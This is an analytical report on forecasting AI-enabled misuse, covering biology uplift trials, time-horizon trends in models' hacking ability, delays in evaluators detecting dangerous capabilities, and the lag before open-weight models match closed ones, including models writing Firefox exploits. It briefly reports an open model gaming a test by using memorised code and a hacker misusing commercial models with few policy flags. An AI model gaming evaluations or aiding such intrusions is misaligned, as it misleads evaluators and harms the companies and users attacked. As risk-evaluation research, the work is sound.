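The biology evidence comes from experiments on how much AI helps people, not from records of attacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, the one with 153 participants that CSIS cites. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. People with little laboratory experience attempted practical tasks relevant to misuse, and were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

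With only nine completions in all, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When all the tasks were pooled, the estimated improvement was about 1.4 times, but the range still included no benefit.

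*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists this trial beside others. These four are the most relevant:

| Published | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 | laboratory | no evidence that AI helped |
| 2025 | 10 | laboratory | trend in favour of AI, too few people to be sure |
| 2026 | 153 | laboratory | no significant difference in completion |
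| 2026 | 57 | computer | large improvement with AI |

In the computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is apparently an odds ratio, since accuracy rose just over threefold. The difference between this result and the laboratory ones may not be due entirely to physical work, because the tasks and participants also differed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates directly and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical execution separately.

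*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the large trial by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports that the models often gave wrong advice, which held participants back in addition to their lack of hands-on skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. This matters for a forecast because better models can remove bad advice much faster than they can give someone practice at a laboratory bench. The null result describes the models of mid-2025, and evaluators should not assume that it still holds.

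### What lengthens the interval

Criminals seem to have taken up voice cloning quickly, which makes it a useful check on the explanations above. In April 2017 the Canadian start-up Lyrebird demonstrated software that could imitate a person's voice from about a minute of recording, though the results sounded robotic. In March 2019 a British energy company sent about €220,000 to fraudsters after its chief executive took a phone call from someone who sounded like his boss in Germany. The company's insurer believed the fraudsters had used voice-cloning software but published no proof.

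Easier alternatives explain much of the delay with Spectre and adversarial inputs. Fraudsters also had an easy alternative to voice cloning, since they could already impersonate executives by email. But a cloned voice strengthened the old fraud, because a victim who doubted an email might trust a familiar voice on the phone. Spectre mostly gave attackers a harder way to do what they could already do. An evaluator should therefore ask whether a new ability offers an alternative to criminals' existing methods or fixes a weakness in them.

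The prospect of profit also made the fraud more attractive than a Spectre attack. One successful call brought the fraudsters a large sum at once, whereas a thief reading memory through Spectre can't know in advance whether that memory holds anything worth selling. But uncertain profit deters only attackers who need to make money. Governments and their contractors have kept running influence campaigns that reach almost nobody, perhaps because the people running them answer to officials who want to see activity. A forecast based on what criminals can earn would not have predicted these campaigns.

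Physical work slows down people acting alone more than organisations. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes lone actors as still limited by expertise and physical execution, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon in 1995, but its attempts with biological weapons failed. The sect could not overcome every practical difficulty, but its chemical attack shows that the need for physical work does not by itself prevent attacks.

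Physical work and tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to write down, are separate barriers that can fall at different speeds, though people often group them together. In software, one expert can put the skill into a tool that anyone can run, as Immunity did with Spectre and as coding agents have done for novices on hacking puzzles. In a laboratory, this requires automation, which has begun. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan and carry out molecular biology experiments from requests in ordinary language. People still built the laboratory, kept it supplied and stepped in when equipment failed, and the work so far does not show that a novice could do anything dangerous with it.

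Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, think the tacit-knowledge barrier was weaker to begin with than many assumed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience to stop misuse. The trial results don't settle this. Few novices in either group finished the core tasks, which suggests that inexperience was an obstacle over eight weeks, but eight weeks is a short time for someone determined to learn.

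Fast defences also lengthen the interval, but not dependably. For Spectre, processor and software makers released protections early, and Cloudflare had added its own before it published its research. However, VUSec's attack on Google Cloud got around protections that had not fixed the underlying causes, and WannaCry spread despite Microsoft's patch because many people had not installed it. Voice cloning has no patch, so each company has to change how it approves payments, and fraudsters can keep looking for those that have not.

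### Attacks that nobody recorded

The lack of recorded attacks in these cases may not reflect a lack of attacks. *Meltdown and Spectre*, the website of Spectre's discoverers, states that they don't know whether anyone has abused the flaws, and that exploitation leaves no traces in traditional log files.

A lack of recorded attacks is stronger evidence that few occurred when each attack is more likely to come to light. If each attack independently has probability d of coming to light, the probability of recording none of n attacks is (1−d)^n. When d is one half, five or more attacks are unlikely to have occurred, because the chance of missing all five is only about 3%. When d is one in a hundred, there could have been nearly 300 attacks before the chance of missing them all fell to 5%. For an attack that leaves no ordinary traces, one in a hundred may well be closer to the true value than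 one half.

The chance of detection also depends on the kind of attack. Mass malware has to run on many machines, and antivirus companies collect samples from them, so this objection only slightly weakens Virus Bulletin's forecast about widespread malware. A spy agency that used Spectre against a few chosen targets might never appear in any record. Even known code can go undetected for a while. No antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged the leaked Linux exploit until Voisin wrote about it, after which 27 of 63 did.

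Official indicators don't settle whether Spectre has been exploited. CVELogic's *CVE 2017 5753* gives the first variant an EPSS score of 93.84%, which would make a recorded attempt in the next 30 days almost certain, while CISA assesses that it has not been exploited. Both could be right, because EPSS also counts failed attempts and researchers' tests, though the CVELogic copy is undated. Both could also miss a quiet, successful theft. Cloudflare's three-year search is better evidence because the company knew what to look for on its own machines, but it covers only one company.

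Apruzzese and colleagues are equally careful about adversarial inputs. They end their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." Their phishing data consist of pages about which the detector was uncertain, so they would not include a highly successful adversarial page. The detector would have been confident that such a page was harmless, and nobody would have inspected it.

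Detection is much less of a problem for the persuasion and biology experiments. Velez and colleagues compared randomly assigned groups, so their finding that covert persuasion had a small effect doesn't depend on catching manipulators. The same is true of the laboratory trials. These studies measure how much an ability helps under stated conditions but not how many people have tried to misuse it, so they can supplement attack records but not replace them.

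Some attacks are easier to detect than others, which also distorts the comparison between cases. A company that loses €220,000 notices the loss, even if it can't tell how the caller produced the voice, whereas someone whose password leaked through a processor flaw may never find out. This must explain some of the apparent difference between voice cloning and Spectre. In a survival analysis, Spectre should be entered as almost nine years without recorded mass exploitation, with a missing value for targeted attacks.

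## Estimating how fast an unreliable capability becomes reliable

Attack records contain little information about how long AI models take to go from occasionally succeeding at a task to succeeding reliably. Evaluators estimate this by giving successive models the same tasks and extrapolating the trend, which they usually express as a time horizon.

### How AISI measures a time horizon

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes the measurement for hacking skills:

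1. Evaluators assemble self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. The longest would take a human expert 12 hours.
2. They work out how long each task takes an expert. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
3. They run each model on the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
4. They work out how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which it is 80%.
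5. They plot the horizons of the best models against time and fit an exponential curve, which gives the doubling time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning AISI would expect it to succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

The method comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With k = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. METR expects higher reliabilities to follow a similar trend, but nobody has checked this at the reliability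 an attacker with a single try would need.

The curve averages over tasks that may differ greatly. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average can therefore rise smoothly even if many tasks each go abruptly from failure to success.

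AISI uses a low, fixed token limit to keep results comparable over time, and accepts that this understates what models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, and thinks recent models would probably do better with more.

### Published doubling times

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the hacking horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* called its eight-month figure an upper bound, so progress may already have been faster. In February 2026 AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Leaving out any single model keeps that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then clearly exceeded both trends, and in May AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

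Other estimates are similar. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos Preview is included. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, reports a doubling time of roughly five months for hacking. A study by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts alongside the models, found that offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for software over a longer period.

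| Estimate | Skill | Reliability | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | software | 50% | 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months |
| METR's data, calculated by AISI | software | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| Lyptus Research | hacking | 50% | since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | hacking | 50% | since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| Peters | hacking | 50% | to June 2025 | about 5 months |
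| AISI, November 2025 | hacking | 50% and 80% | to late 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | hacking | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.7 months |

Estimates that start in 2024 are mostly shorter than those that start in 2019, which suggests that progress has accelerated. A forecaster who fits one curve to the whole record will therefore tend to predict dates that are too late.

The studies agree much more closely on doubling times than on the horizons themselves. In mid-2025, AISI put the best models' 50% horizon for hacking at over an hour, while Peters put it at six minutes. A tenfold difference is about 3.3 doublings, so two evaluators who both assumed 4.7 months per doubling would disagree by 16 months on when models will reach a given level.

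*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's software data and found the same pattern. METR treats its human completion times as exact, although many come from a few attempts or from guesses. Allowing for that uncertainty never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 4.7 months per doubling, an error that large would move a projected date by nearly six months. If METR's stronger experts tended to take the harder tasks, that might change the doubling time as well, but the reanalysis could not test whether they did.

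### A projection and what happened

Suppose that in autumn 2025 a forecaster wanted to know when models would reach 80% reliability on tasks that take experts eight hours. Sonnet 4.5's horizon at that reliability was 16 minutes. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or about 4.9 doublings. At 8 months per doubling, that would take 39 months, until the end of 2028. At 4.7 months per doubling, it would take 23 months, until August 2027.

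About seven months after Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, within the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

The comparison exaggerates the error, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it came out. But even if the best model's horizon had been an hour, reaching eight hours would have taken three doublings, or 14 months at the faster rate. Six tasks are also a small sample. Solving all six is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54% on tasks of that length, so the 80% horizon could still have been shorter than eight hours. AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

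Equal numbers of doublings may not be equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In hacking, progress from 16 minutes to eight hours was much faster than the trend. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern as METR's, the forecaster should have expected it to be slower than the trend, because most of that increase was above 30 minutes.

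Forecasters of software skills made a similar error. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model measured at that point was at about five hours. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, that increase would have taken nearly nine months, but Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after the previous leader. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true increase might have been almost nothing or several times larger than estimated.

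### From a low success rate to a high one

A doubling time also gives an estimate of how long a model's success rate on one task will take to rise. The simplest way is to use Ord's half-life model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. The success rate on a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. A model that succeeds 5% of the time is attempting a task 4.3 times as long as its horizon. To succeed 80% of the time, it needs a horizon 3.1 times as long as the task. The horizon must therefore grow about 13-fold, which takes 3.7 doublings.

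| Success rate now | Doublings needed to reach 80% | Wait at 4.7 months each | Wait at 8 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.6 | 21 months | 37 months |
| 5% | 3.7 | 18 months | 30 months |
| 30% | 2.4 | 11 months | 19 months |
| 50% | 1.6 | 8 months | 13 months |

The time needed to reach 80% reliability varies much less than the starting success rate. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts is 60 times less reliable than one that succeeds 30% of the time, but it needs only about twice as long. These estimates depend on the assumed curve. With METR's logistic curve and k = 1, going from 5% to 80% takes 6.2 doublings (29 months at the faster rate) instead of 3.7.

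Some abilities have improved at roughly this speed. On software tasks that take people at least an hour, the best models AISI tested succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and over 40% of the time by mid-2025. Under Ord's model, that rise requires at least 1.7 doublings, which would take at least 14 months at 8 months per doubling. It actually took about a year and a half. Progress was much faster in Anthropic's Firefox test, where the number of working exploits rose from 2 to 181 in about a month.

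*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026) measured reliability separately for each flaw. In June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues gave Anthropic's models 18 published security fixes for Firefox and asked the models to reproduce the flaws that had been fixed. The three best models had 50 trials on each flaw. The researchers counted working exploits in a separate test with three trials per flaw.

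| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reproduced on all 50 trials | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Working exploits | 1 | 2 | 8 |

In an earlier round with three trials per flaw, Opus 4.8 had reproduced 11 of the 18 flaws at least once, but it was completely consistent on only one. A forecaster comparing only the two Opus models would have seen no increase in complete consistency, yet Mythos Preview was completely consistent on seven flaws. Part of this pattern comes from the strict standard, because a model that reproduces a flaw 98% of the time will succeed in all 50 trials only about 36% of the time. Opus 4.8 may therefore have become more reliable on several flaws without the count changing.

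The models differed more on 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits, at an average cost of about $2,000, and the other models produced none. Opus 4.8 came close in several trials, but a count of working exploits doesn't include near successes.

Anthropic turned off its safeguards for these tests, and the Firefox trials used one browser component in isolation. Xiao and colleagues also point out that an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Even so, Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, while fixes were typically public for 19 days before users could install them in a new release.

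### Sudden jumps and new checkpoints

In AISI's April 2026 test, Mythos Preview finished the simulated network The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

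The increase from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If the two checkpoints were equally good and each made ten attempts, a difference at least that large would occur about 37% of the time. The first success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

Trend lines used for forecasting usually have one point per model, placed at its release date. But a developer can keep training a model after evaluators have tested it, and the new checkpoint may keep the same name. A test result is strictly valid only for the checkpoint tested, and an evaluator who waits for the next product launch before updating a forecast can miss an improvement that has already happened.

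Improvement can be abrupt. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. But these runs had safeguards off, no security team and a head start from a setup error. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying the institute had expected the network to "hold for a lot longer". The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its networks before.

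GPT-5.6 Sol's results were all zeros, so no curve fitted to them could have predicted this. They were equally compatible with a first success in one month or in five years. Ord's model doesn't help either, because it needs a starting success rate above zero.

Time and cost can still show improvement after success rates reach 100%. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, about 60% less on both measures. An attacker would benefit from that difference, which the models' identical success rates don't show.

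### Tests that run out of difficult tasks

A test is saturated when the best models succeed at nearly everything on it, so it can no longer distinguish between them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added longer tasks to delay this, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

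AISI has run into the same problem when measuring hacking. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had success rates close to 100% on its longest tasks, so AISI could not tell how quickly their reliability would fall on longer ones. Its estimates for both models therefore have very high upper bounds, which makes the trend least certain when the abilities it measures are most dangerous. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon at all.

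A saturated benchmark can also make a capability look more reliable than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, 39% is the better starting point for forecasting how well the model would do on newly published flaws.

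### Measuring progress before the first success

A test that a model always fails gives no trend, so researchers have looked for ways to measure how close a failure was. Phuong (2024), in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on Google DeepMind's tests, calls the quantity of interest the "time to trigger": how long it will be before a model that now fails an evaluation passes it. Phuong said that very little work existed on measuring it, and described three approaches:

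- Evaluators divide the task into subtasks and predict the chance of completing the whole from the results on the parts.
- A person helps the model by choosing the best of several options that it proposes at each step.
- When the model can't make progress even with help, evaluators record a person solving the task and calculate how likely the model would have been to produce the same solution.

Together these approaches give the number of bits of assistance the model needs. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one of four for the model gives it two bits. If a person has to make such a four-way choice at ten points in a task, the model needs 20 bits. If only one option works each time and the model would otherwise choose at random, it would succeed alone about once in a million attempts. A later model that needs help at only five points needs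 10 bits and would succeed alone about once in a thousand attempts. Both models would probably score zero in a test with ten attempts, but the drop from 20 bits to 10 is a large improvement.

Evaluators could plot the number of bits over time and extend the line to zero. If the number fell from 20 to 10 in six months, a straight line would predict unaided success after another six months. Phuong presented this as a hope, not an established method. The decline may not follow a straight line, because the last few bits may be the hardest to remove. The measure may also overstate how far a model is from success, because the model may assign a low probability to a person's solution if it would solve the task in a different way.

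Better testing can also look like progress in the model. On most of DeepMind's tests, scores rose by about 20% in the two or three months between two versions of Gemini, Google's AI model. When the team tried to get better results from a model, scores rose by about another 30% within a few weeks. A trend in bits is therefore weak evidence of progress unless evaluators put similar effort into every model.

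Counting completed steps is simpler. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on AISI's first two networks, before any model had finished either one. The models got further with larger token budgets, and each tenfold increase added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. If a model gets two-thirds of the way through a task on a small budget, an evaluator can therefore run it on a larger one to see whether it could already finish, without waiting for a better model. But step counts treat all steps as equally hard, so a model can complete 30 of 32 steps and still be a long way from the end.

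High scores on individual skills may also be a warning, even if the model never completes the whole task. On separate hacking challenges run by Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% success in simulated network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. Irregular's challenges differ from AISI's, so these figures can't explain the Zero Energy results, but they show that a model with no successes on a hard network can already have most of the individual skills.

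### How late evaluators notice

Even when a capability improves steadily, evaluators may take a while to discover that it has passed a dangerous level. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this delay. They rank tests by the level of danger each can detect and assume that evaluators report the highest level that any test has found. The reported level is therefore a lower bound on the true one. If r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u, the chance of noticing that a system at level y has passed a threshold y* is:

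1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

Only tests for levels between the threshold and the system's true ability contribute to the integral. Suppose each level is one doubling of the time horizon and r is 0.5 at every level. When the system is one doubling past the threshold, there is a 39% chance that evaluators have noticed. That chance reaches 50% after about 1.4 doublings, or six and a half months at 4.7 months per doubling. If evaluators have no tests for the first doubling past the threshold, it takes 11 months to reach 50%.

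Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing effort between tests close to what models can currently do and tests for much more severe dangers. The first kind tracks steady progress, and the second limits the delay if a model improves suddenly. The formula is hard to use because nobody has good measurements of r, and their model assumes that all dangers lie on a single scale.

A later simulation, in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025), included the cost of testing. The paper found that doubling the time a task takes a human roughly doubles the cost of running a model on it, so testing budgets have to keep growing as models become capable of longer tasks. The simulation assumes that evaluators who run short of money drop the hardest tasks first. Evaluators who then relied on a weighted score were late to notice that models had passed a threshold of about two weeks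 of human work, and some never noticed. Those who estimated a time horizon had no such delay, even on small budgets, because they could infer performance on long tasks from a curve fitted to results on shorter ones.

That result is probably too favourable to time horizons. The simulated models follow the same type of curve that the method assumes. Bova also gave every curve the same slope, although the slopes in METR's data vary considerably. Evaluators of real models have to guess the slope beyond their longest tasks, and AISI could not determine it for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

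Neither model includes the time needed to build and run the tests. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, and it doesn't measure every new model. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 and published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. At 4.7 months per doubling, the length of the tasks that models can complete would have more than doubled in that time.

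## Estimating when attackers will have the capability

Once a model can do something dangerous reliably, evaluators need to estimate when attackers will be able to use that capability. A capability first shown in a closed model can reach attackers through misuse of the developer's own service, through resold or stolen access, or through a later open-weight model with the same capability. Attackers need only one of these routes, so the estimate should be the earliest date at which any of them becomes available.

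### From a closed model to an attacker

Misuse of a model sold to the public can begin on the day of release. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten breaches of their usage policies. According to Uren, this is because nobody can tell criminal hacking from legitimate security work without knowing the user's intent.

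OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models that are best at writing exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration should delay misuse, though attackers can still try to steal or rent a registered organisation's account.

The NCSC's November warning mentioned illegally resold access. It is hard to tell when resale begins, because a buyer looks much like any other customer and a model's test scores don't predict when somebody will sell an account. A cautious forecaster can assume that resold access exists from the day a model goes on general sale. For a restricted model such as Mythos Preview, the risk depends on how many organisations have accounts and how well they protect them.

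Open-weight models are easier to date because their release dates and test scores are public. They may also matter more for ordinary crime. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, so they would gain most from an AI agent they can run privately and use for many tasks. If Saxe is right, much of the harm will begin before criminals have a model as strong as Mythos Preview, and a forecast based on that milestone will be too late.

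### Measuring the open-weight lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open model lags behind closed ones by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or higher score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became downloadable on 4 November 2026 with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was still the best open model, and the lag was 93 days. The lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a stronger open model, so any estimate needs a date.

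Raschka's figures are for general ability. The four-month lag in hacking for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes from an AISI test that gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model on different tasks, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI's method, based on item response theory, estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so it can place models on one scale even if they attempted different tasks. A lead of 400 points on this scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task 10% of the time, a model 400 points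 ahead would solve it about 53% of the time.

Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | hacking | models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
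| AISI, July 2026 | short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | network attacks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | general | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | hacking, by time horizon | several | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general | average | 3 months |
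| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general | average | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leading models in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch AI's averages suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. The two used different tests and models, so their results don't show which ability spreads faster. A forecaster interested in hacking should use the hacking estimates, which put the lag at about 4 to 7 months for 2026.

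### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tasks. On the network The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI also treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results, because it has only a few networks.

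Whether GLM-5.3 lags behind closed models depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, higher than two leading closed models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, however, it completed only 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but Irregular had begun to see the same progression in closed models with GPT-5.2, released about eight months before GLM-5.3.

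Memorization may account for part of this difference. Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code memorized during training. Closed models do this too, so memorization inflates the scores of both open and closed models, and its effect on the lag is unclear. Private tests avoid some of the problem. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI built.

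The lag also depends on whether an open model has to match a closed model's first success or its reliability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July. It completed the test network The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos Preview in April. The open model's first success therefore came less than four months later, and the difference between one success and three could easily be chance. By then, however, the best closed models were completing the network in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits, gaining full control of the target program on none of the 41 tasks, compared with about 20 for the best closed models.

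All these estimates measure how long open models took to match earlier closed models, whereas a forecaster wants to know how long they will take to match today's. The two lags are equal only if progress is steady. Suppose the best closed model scores 10 in January, 11 in February and 12 in March, then jumps to 20 in April. If an open model scores 12 in June, the measured lag is three months, but that is little help in predicting when an open model will reach 20. AISI similarly warns that the lag it measured in July doesn't predict when open models will repeat the April jumps in Mythos Preview's and GPT-5.5's scores.

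In May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had already arrived. GLM-5.3's weights had come out at the end of August, only about three months after the forecast. Whether Barry's estimate of six to seven months agrees depends on the date it is counted back from. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview was public, but counting back from Barry's article gives March or April, when Anthropic announced it.

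There is little evidence about other dangerous skills, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about them from its hacking results. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks as well as hacking.

### An open-weight model against Firefox

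Epoch AI tested what GLM-5.3 could do with security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 in computing each. A user would only have to open the attacker's web page for the exploit to steal a file from their computer.

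The six releases include every version current between 17 September and 26 October, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). The model received the browser, a few simple tools and the information public on the release day. After an initial instruction, it worked without help, and no provider's safeguards intervened. It had up to 48 hours for each release, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

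This was a much stronger result than Opus 4.6's in March, because GLM-5.3's exploits got past Firefox's normal protections. The test was also more realistic than the one Anthropic reported in June, in which Mythos Preview attacked a single browser component. GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download within three months of the June result and within six months of the March one. Attackers had access to this ability for about two months before Epoch AI published its test at the end of October.

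The six successes were not independent, so they are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Epoch AI reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder.

The $1,000 also leaves out most of what the researchers spent. Their total for Firefox was more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker would have to pay for some of this preparation, but only once. $100,000 spread over a year of weekly releases adds about $1,900 per exploit, which a criminal group could still afford.

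The team spent around another $100,000 on similar attempts against Google Chrome, which failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider these failures strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open models, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro as a candidate, and its weights came out within a week of their article.

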